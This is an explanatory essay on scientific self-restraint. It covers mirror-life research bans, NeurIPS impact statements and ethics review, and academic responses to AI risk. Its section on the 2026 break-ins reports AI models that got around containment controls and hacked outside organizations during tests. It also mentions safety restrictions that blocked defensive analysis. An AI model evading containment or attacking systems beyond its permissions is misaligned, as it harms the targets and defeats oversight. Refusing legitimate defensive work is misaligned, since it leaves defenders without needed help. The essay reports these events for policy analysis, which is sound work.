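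The 2024 group did not think that weakening the organisms, the safeguard adopted at Asilomar, would make mirror life safe. A weakened mirror bacterium might escape through evolution or human error, and someone else could deliberately remove its safeguards. The group also saw little benefit in creating mirror life. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

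Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted controls on a few key components, but no new limits on most work with mirror-image molecules.

Some of the signers had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working toward a mirror cell until she studied the risks. Most of the group at first doubted that the danger was serious. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, a commentary in The Scientist, synthetic biologists described themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who rarely called for a ban.

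### What funders and institutions did

Public agencies had been funding this work only a few years earlier. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that planned to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related projects. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects. In a statement published by Think Global Health, researchers said they knew of no scientist still trying to create mirror life. They could not rule out secret work, but a goal this difficult would be hard to pursue without substantial funding.

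The signers helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organize further discussion. One of the appeals issued at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 was that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk. At an Institut Pasteur conference in Paris that June, the chair of the institute's ethics committee said research to create mirror life should not go ahead. Meetings followed in Manchester and Washington, and organizers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026.

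Ireland reports that several American funders publicly refused to support research aimed at mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, but it cannot impose one. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) repeated the scientists' warning and found few likely benefits beyond satisfying curiosity.

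The first real penalty came in July 2026, when a footnote in a US policy listed creating mirror organisms among the experiments that the government will not fund. Within 19 months, scientists' warning had become a condition of federal grants. The ban does not apply to private funding or other countries, and no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu.

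### Is the warning premature?

The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he argues that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Such research could lead to new medicines or enzymes that break down plastic. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early.

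The signers largely agree with Zhu about the timing. They thought mirror life was at least ten years away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Zhu takes this as a reason to wait, whereas the signers take it as a reason to act while few people would lose anything by it. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to predict, but by the time people understand the effects, many depend on it.

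The evidence is incomplete. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium. But Ireland found it less certain that such a bacterium would evade the immune system. The institute's Paul-Enguerrand Fady has called for laboratory tests of this, which would not require building a mirror organism. If the tests showed that immune systems responded well, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

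The sharpest practical disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins. A mirror version could make long mirror proteins much more cheaply, but it would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists consider building one a red line, but Zhu's laboratory is trying to do so, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Fady opposes building one. He did tell Ireland that he could accept one outside a living cell if its makers never took the next step, but nobody has explained who would enforce that promise.

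### Research that nobody depends on yet

Few biologists had to give up anything when they renounced mirror life. By contrast, when the biosecurity board objected to the bird flu papers, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the experiments, and other laboratories had staff and grants for similar work. The dispute over mirror ribosomes fits this pattern. Scientists mostly agree that nobody should make a mirror organism, which nobody was close to doing, but they disagree about the ribosome, which a working laboratory wants to build.

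Careers are only part of the explanation. Defenders of gain-of-function research think it can help prevent a natural pandemic and that some of its questions can't be answered any other way. Mirror bacteria offered little that chemists could not make by other means. Biologists may therefore have renounced them because they gave up little by doing so, regardless of how far the research had progressed. Adamala did give up a project of her own, but she could keep building ordinary synthetic cells with much the same skills. A flu virologist who accepted Lipsitch's estimate would have had to abandon experiments that had no substitute as obvious.

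The US policy has the same limit as the scientists' agreement. It bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms but does not mention mirror ribosomes. Unless an agency decides otherwise, a university laboratory can apparently still seek a federal grant to build a mirror ribosome.

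## Impact statements at machine-learning conferences

The 2026 federal policy on dangerous biology leaves out nearly all purely computational research. Often, no one formally asks American machine-learning researchers about the effects of a new method until they submit a paper to a conference. In 2020 NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, began requiring each paper to have an impact statement describing the work's possible effects on society, including harmful ones.

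### Hecht's proposal

The idea had come to prominence in March 2018 through ACM's Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers chaired by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) argued in *It's Time to Do Something*, a reissue of the original blog post, that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms. They compared this to medical researchers describing what a treatment cures and ignoring its side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers should insist that authors discuss "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support their claims with references.

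The group suggested, as a simple first test of what was reasonable, that related papers should address any harm that had received significant press coverage. Someone who designed a new system for hiring people online to do small tasks would have to discuss how little such work often pays. Ideally the designer would change the system to prevent very low pay, or at least name the laws that could prevent that.

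In *The ethics of computer science*, Gibney (2018) reported that authors who failed to disclose harms would risk rejection. But Hecht's group thought conferences should publish a paper that did more harm than good, as long as its authors were open about it. The group was stricter about grants, arguing that taxpayers should not have to pay for research likely to hurt them. It also wanted universities to treat a habit of choosing harmful projects like plagiarism, as a reason to deny someone a job or tenure. That penalty might have changed what people worked on, but conferences do not make hiring or tenure decisions, and NeurIPS adopted only the disclosure idea.

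The proposal started a long, combative thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, according to Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age*. "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role," one commenter wrote. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that follows a person from one camera to another, told Axios that researchers could not control what "bad guys" did with new technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, called the reluctance to discuss such effects "frankly shocking".

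### GPT-2 and YOLO

In February 2019, Clark's employer, OpenAI, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam, disinformation and impersonation. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

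Critics of the decision accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that academics could not check its results or study defenses against the model without access to it. Supporters thought the field should practice withholding work before it built something more dangerous. OpenAI could not make anyone else wait. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had tried to reproduce the full model, decided against releasing his version after talking with OpenAI's staff. But that August two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

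Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast program for finding and labeling objects in images, as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Axios reported that after a member of the military told him at a conference how exciting it would be to use the program on drone footage, he added a note to his next paper saying that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do. In February 2020, during an online argument about the new NeurIPS rule, he announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy. Other developers released a fourth version of YOLO two months later.

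### The 2020 rule at NeurIPS

The call for papers told authors to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, "both positive and negative". The statement did not count toward the page limit, and if a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the statement did not apply.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference gave conflicting signals about penalties. The conference said in its call for papers that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds, but promised in its FAQ not to reject one solely because of its impact statement. Both could be true, since a study can be unethical even if its impact statement is well written, but submitting researchers had some reason to be confused.

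Technical reviewers could flag a paper that worried them. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) described a plan in which a flagged paper would then need a positive assessment from a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics. In practice, the program chairs sent these reviewers only the 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on the condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions that year, so it rejected about one in 2,400 for ethical reasons.

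### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 published papers and measured their length and wording. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. One author in ten effectively opted out, sometimes by writing only "Not applicable". The differences between fields were large.

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length |
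|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

The authors' employers made less difference. Authors opted out in 11% of papers written entirely by academics and 7% (only eight papers) of those written entirely in industry. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Some of its authors had worked mainly on analyzing misuse, bias and similar problems, and few university groups could afford staff for that work.

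Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped their contents by theme. The most common was efficiency, in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed employment, and 6% discussed the media, mainly the spread of misinformation. Loss of human control over AI was not among the 11 types of impact the team identified. Several of the common themes, such as efficiency, are technical strengths that authors would have claimed for their work without a rule requiring impact statements.

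Neither study counted how many authors named a specific harm. As a rough substitute, Ashurst and colleagues searched for synonyms of "negative" and found them in 80% of statements, compared with 90% for synonyms of "positive". A word search cannot distinguish a careful warning from a passing remark, and Nanayakkara and colleagues often found vague language when they read the statements. Almost two-thirds of the authors in their sample mentioned who might be affected, but often named only a field such as healthcare. About 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, and they rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones.

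One team wrote that its work "does not have any negative societal impacts". Another described the benefits of its method for training software by trial and error, then added that any such method "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". This warning is true, but it applies equally to hundreds of other papers.

A team that developed a planning algorithm for community health workers wrote a more helpful statement. The team explained that the algorithm could handle thousands of cases at once, far more than a person could, which might encourage health programs to replace the workers with automated calls and texts. It also warned that a worker's data-entry mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation.

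NeurIPS now gives good advice on writing a useful impact statement. It asks authors to consider what could go wrong if the technology works as intended, if it gives wrong results, and if someone misuses it. A typical statement from the group that trained a model to identify strangers from a snapshot would mention that facial recognition raises privacy concerns. A more useful statement would report how often the model found the right name from a single street photograph, and which groups of people it misidentified most. It would also explain what a stalker could do with the model that existing tools did not already allow, and describe the group's precautions, such as giving access only to organizations that search for missing people and keeping a record of every search. Reviewers could check much of this, and the researchers would have to run extra tests to write it.

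Few authors seem to have put much work into their impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which just under half of the researchers had spent less than an hour on theirs, and the vast majority had spent less than two.

### The checklist and ethics reviews since 2021

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors had wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They now had to answer a list of questions about their paper, including whether they had discussed its potential negative effects on society. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted toward the page limit. The conference raised that limit from eight pages to nine, though authors could use the extra page for other material, such as another experiment.

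Authors could also answer "no" to a question without risking rejection for it. The chairs wanted reviewers to reward candor about harm. There is a good argument for this, since authors won't admit a risk if they expect to be punished for it, but a rule that accepts any honest answer cannot stop a project.

Ethics review continued separately, and by 2021 its expert reviewers could advise on papers but not reject them. The figures for 2021 come from Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, and most of those for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023).

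| Year | Submissions | Papers for ethics review | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13, after screening for technical quality | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 flagged | Rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | No figures given |

The 2022 and 2023 totals include a separate track for datasets. The 2022 outcomes come from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), which gives a slightly higher count of flagged papers.

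Whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees as an experiment. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Late in the process, the chairs searched all submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged. Reviewers also often flagged papers unnecessarily. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical problem in 103 of the 419 papers that reviewers had flagged in the main track.

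Reviewers flagged 3.8% of NeurIPS submissions for ethics in 2023, down from 4.4% in 2022. NeurIPS took the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The rate in the dataset track did fall sharply, from 25% to 11%. But in the main track, the conference had changed the form to make reviewers name a specific concern, which they had not done for 80 of the papers they flagged in 2022. Excluding those papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023.

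### Codes and checklists in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023. Most of it lists things for authors to consider, including whether people could use their technology to injure, discriminate or deceive. A few parts are stricter. According to the NeurIPS handbook (2026), the conference does not accept "research whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". It can withdraw a published paper, inform the authors' employers and impose sanctions at future conferences. The weapons clause is narrow enough that YOLO would have passed, because Redmon's goal was to recognize objects of every kind.

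NeurIPS presents enforcement as a last resort. Its call for ethics reviewers (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and reserves rejection for rare, gross violations. In past cases, the conference invited authors to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers 21,575 submissions but gives no figures on ethics.

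NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out the checklist. Researchers often include their answers when they post papers online, and the answers vary widely. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, a statistics paper from November 2026, mentions a benefit but then says, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." *MLE Agents* (2026), on AI systems that do machine-learning engineering on their own, also answers "No" and then lists the risks it doesn't discuss, including unsafe changes to models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls its own effects "negligible" but says its field has clear potential harms, which it discusses in an appendix.

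The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference, kept the separate statement. Its 2025 template offered a ready-made version for ordinary papers, in which authors acknowledged many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". But ICML told authors who used copyrighted material to address the issue in their statement. The 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional box for flagging a paper for reasons that include "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact".

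### Objections and replies

Many researchers object that they cannot predict how others will use a general method. Hecht's group answered that researchers already speculate about benefits, and that some harms, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs, were obvious years in advance. This is a strong reply to anyone whose paper promises in its introduction that the work will cure diseases, but a weaker one to a mathematician who promises no benefits.

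A related complaint is that computer scientists have no training in forecasting social effects. NeurIPS responded by recruiting separate ethics reviewers. It had 105 of them in 2021, many from other disciplines. But when two of them assessed the same paper that year, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem.

An impact statement takes an hour or two to write, a small burden next to months of research. The requirement may do more harm by changing how researchers see ethics. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticizes the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious, and warns that it leads researchers to associate ethics with bureaucracy. Boilerplate may be no better than silence if it lets authors and reviewers feel they have dealt with the subject, although Hecht's group, which had expected some boilerplate, considered it better.

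The most serious objection is that ethics review could restrict free inquiry. In December 2020 Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, publicly attacked the NeurIPS rejections and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias among its ethics reviewers. The organizers could reply that they had rejected very few papers, that technical reviewers and program chairs took part in each decision, and that authors remained free to publish elsewhere. These points are good reasons not to fear censorship, but they also make it doubtful that the process prevents much harm.

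### Effects on research

Ethics review has changed the substance of some papers. In 2021, reviewers asked some authors to run additional experiments, switch datasets or restrict access to their code. But in many cases where reviewers found a problem, they only recommended that the authors discuss it. Nishi and colleagues found that few ICLR authors whose papers were rejected later changed their methods, and that some of the changes protected only the people in the data.

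The three authors interviewed for that study said peer review shaped papers more than projects. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. Three volunteers from 25 invitations are weak evidence about researchers in general, but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also reports that computer scientists usually think about harm in hindsight, such as when a conference asks for a statement.

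The statements may have led some researchers to drop a project, which an analysis of published papers would miss, or to choose a different one next time, which nobody has shown. The clearest influence on decisions earlier in the research process was indirect. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own reviews, and Stanford's review takes place before researchers receive funding.

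On this evidence, the requirement mostly changed how authors described their research. A machine-learning author who considers an impact statement pointless can comply by writing one sentence. When security conferences require authors to report a flaw to the maker of the affected product, compliance is easier to verify.

The 2026 guidance also exempts much of the research that could matter most for AI risk. NeurIPS tells researchers who improve image or text generators that they might mention fake videos made for disinformation. Researchers who develop a general algorithm for training neural networks do not have to mention that it could help people build such generators faster. The exemption keeps thousands of papers from carrying the same warning, but it would also let a team that halved the cost of training every large AI model leave the consequences out of its paper.

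## How university computer scientists have responded to AI risk

Machine-learning conferences ask authors very little about AI risk, so university computer scientists have mostly responded to it in open letters, surveys and interviews. They disagree about how serious the risk is and what they should do about it. In most of their joint statements, they have asked companies or governments to act and have placed no limits on their own research.

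### Principles, a boycott and a one-sentence warning

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought more than 100 AI researchers and others to the Asilomar conference center. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. The organizers borrowed the location and name of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, and its idea that scientists should agree on precautions before anyone gets hurt.

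The Asilomar AI Principles were much more general than the 1975 Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA, which had worked because it set graded containment levels and had NIH backing. One principle was that development teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", and another was that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. Neither specified what a team had to do differently, and no funder was prepared to enforce them.

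The next year, AI researchers penalized a South Korean university over a military AI center. KAIST, one of the country's leading science universities, opened the center in February 2018 with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, organized a boycott by more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president gave that assurance almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

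The signers of the SDI pledge had refused money for themselves, whereas Walsh's group withheld collaboration from KAIST, which depended on foreign colleagues for its reputation and could not easily replace them. But KAIST gave up little by making its promise. The president said KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and the center stayed open to work on subjects such as military command systems and navigation for unmanned submarines. The boycott therefore shows that academics can get a quick public commitment from a university, but it does not show that they stopped any research.

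In 2023 the subject shifted from weapons to AI in general. That March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement, which Brookings reproduces. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war.

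The first signers included more than 100 professors of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed and went on building more powerful models. This did not contradict the statement, which did not say who should do what. The statement is good evidence that many professors took the risk seriously, but it was so brief that people with different views could easily sign it, so it shows little about what they wanted done.

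Later statements were more specific. In May 2024 senior academics published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. One of them, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, joined politicians and celebrities in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to CyberScoop, the ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely.

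### What surveys of researchers found

Open letters reflect only the views of people who chose to sign them, so surveys are a better guide to what the rest of the field thinks. The largest survey is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers in a public repository since 2020, and analyzed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations.

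Survey respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, the category for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

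That figure somewhat understates concern about losing control, because the team used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), meaning whether AI does what people want, and for human disempowerment (1.0%). The three categories together come to at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several. The question also measured priorities, so someone who thought AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction might still worry more about misinformation, which was already happening.

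Earlier surveys used other questions and gave a different impression.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from major AI conferences and journals | The probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median answer of 5% |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 475 people | Whether scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
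| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | How they saw AI's risks and benefits | 41% saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 replies | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Their single greatest worry about AI | 3.4% gave existential risk |

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters, when nobody has shown that working on AI makes a person good at predicting its effects. They also note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In their own survey, about 4% of the people invited ended up in the analysis, and those who care about AI's effects on society were probably more likely to reply. All four surveys came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' computers, so none can show what researchers think now.

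Two-thirds of respondents to the 2024 survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. But when describing their greatest worry, nearly a quarter mentioned what users do with AI, such as misusing it or trusting it too much. The team saw some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. The two views are compatible if respondents thought of the creators of AI systems as companies, not as researchers like themselves.

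Researchers also doubted that they controlled the field's direction. Most agreed that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and 51% thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Researchers who think a technology will arrive regardless have less reason to give up a project to prevent it.

### How much research addresses safety

Publication counts are another measure of concern. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research published from 2017 to 2022 was on safety, although the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over that period. The 2024 paper in *Science* gave a similar estimate of 1% to 3%.

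These figures are several years old and include papers from companies. They also depend on what counts as safety, which can range from keeping a robot from hitting people to preventing a future system from deceiving its makers. Even under a broad definition, safety research would be a small specialty. That fits the 2024 survey, in which few researchers made loss of control their main worry. It fits less well with the 2023 survey, in which 70% said safety research should get higher priority, though many academics apparently thought others should do more of it.

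### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Hall 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with American AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to Information Age.

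Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta and Google also reported incidents. In late September, a San Francisco laboratory that monitors AI activity said an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives.

Company employees organized before academics did. In July, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The list later passed 1,300 names, according to the Future of Life Institute. Asking for a way to slow down is more modest than asking for an immediate halt, and it is an easier request to sign for someone still working on the next model.

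### Coxon's resignation

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

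Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards center, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

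These statements are strong evidence that people who build the most capable models sincerely fear them, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because a percentage like Hubinger's is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases. But the people making these judgments had seen unreleased models that professors had not.

Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

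Parnas's resignation from the missile defense panel, like these departures, did not stop the work. He resigned because he doubted that the software would ever be trustworthy, while Coxon and Benton feared systems so capable that nobody could control them. Other experts could test and dispute the technical argument in Parnas's essays. Coxon mostly described what his colleagues believed and how their employers behaved, which outsiders can't easily verify, although Hubinger and Marks supported part of his account while they still worked at Anthropic. Parnas kept his professorship when he left the panel, whereas Coxon gave up his job. In 1985 there was also nothing quite like METR, where someone who had quit over safety could keep examining the same kind of system for a living.

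### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The clearest collective response from universities came on October 13, when more than 400 scientists published an open letter about the break-ins. Nearly 70 were Canadian, including Bengio and Hinton. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

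They warned that such incidents would continue and do far more damage unless companies changed how they developed AI. In the short term, they wanted companies to test hacking-capable models only in strong sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) with no internet connection. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and record failures. Companies would have to report every failure to it, and the reports would eventually become public.

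This was much closer to the 1975 Asilomar statement than the 2017 principles were. The signers named a type of experiment, testing models that can hack, and matched it to a physical precaution that an inspector could check. The reporting rule resembles what security researchers already do with software flaws. But nobody yet had the power to impose any of this on a company. Canada's AI minister had suggested an international board that would regulate testing and collect incident reports, so a government might eventually adopt part of the proposal.

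Few universities have models as capable as the ones that escaped, so most professors could sign the letter and support strict containment without changing how they worked. That made agreement easier, as it had with mirror life.

The 400 signers are also a small part of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024. Even if every signer came from that group, which is unlikely given the security experts among them, only about one in 400 signed. Most of the others probably never saw the letter before it came out, so we can't infer their opinions from their absence. But such a list is weaker evidence of the field's views than the SDI pledge, whose organizers could show that majorities of whole physics departments had signed.

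The scientists signed the letter as individuals, so their signatures did not bind ACM, AAAI or the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments. Riehl does not mention any university department or professional society among the letter's backers. Earlier, in April 2023, 19 current and former AAAI leaders had published a letter on AI's risks and benefits, also in their own names.

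Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, declined to sign and attributed the incidents to ordinary mistakes by developers, according to a short Russian news report by Вильтовский, *«Крёстные отцы ИИ» и 400 учёных потребовали запереть мощные нейросети в «песочницах»*.

### A duty to refuse or slow the work

Academics have drawn at least four conclusions about what they should do, and some hold more than one. The most demanding is that researchers who take the risk seriously must stop contributing to it. Bengio, who founded the Mila AI institute in Montreal, made this case most directly. In September he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a person had done them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Two weeks later he addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and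 asked those at the leading companies to leave if they truly put safety first.

Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, thought that safety teams were not slowing the AI race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He did not condemn people who stay, and he accepted that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, which might help them do good. He also rejected the argument that the United States must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's belief that it alone would use such a system morally. In his view, no company or country was ready to build it safely, and regulation would not come in time.

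One obvious objection is that less cautious people will take over if the most cautious leave. This is a serious worry about safety teams, whose members may be the only people in a company able to object to a release. It is less convincing for someone like Coxon, who was making the models more capable. A company can replace any one such researcher, but few people have that experience, and losing many at once would slow it down. Bengio also had an interest in the outcome, because he had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

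Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, wrote that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning. He had assumed that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would solve it first, and he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out in 2022. His experience alone cannot explain the behavior of the whole field, but he describes a problem that codes of ethics do not address, which is that a professor can sincerely accept a duty to avoid harm and still be slow to notice when it applies.

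Bengio was writing to company employees, but Amelia Zai, a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a similar appeal to her campus. In *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a column for the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, she noted that UCLA's engineering school had opened a $125 million semiconductor center that year with Meta, Broadcom and other companies, and that some computer science laboratories worked with Amazon. She asked researchers in such partnerships to weigh the harms of their work even when doing so conflicted with their ambitions.

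Zai proposed no rule or penalty, so the decision would stay with each researcher. She also quoted William Chang, a doctoral student who doubted that superintelligence was close, giving the usual excuse: "If OpenAI isn't developing the new insane chatbot, somebody else will." His remark shows the weakness of individual restraint. A duty to refuse would be much easier to follow if colleagues accepted it at the same time, as the biologists did in 1974.

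### Harms that are already happening

A second group thinks talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now. Its best-known advocate is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors made a similar argument in a medical ethics journal. They accept that some dangers could kill very large numbers of people, but want any assessment to include current problems such as algorithms that discriminate by race or sex, according to UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

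This position has good evidence behind it. Researchers can measure how often a hiring program rejects qualified women, correct the program and measure again, but nobody can test the risk of human extinction this way. Warning that a product is all-powerful can also advertise it. The 2024 survey suggests that many AI researchers have similar priorities. They and the British public picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

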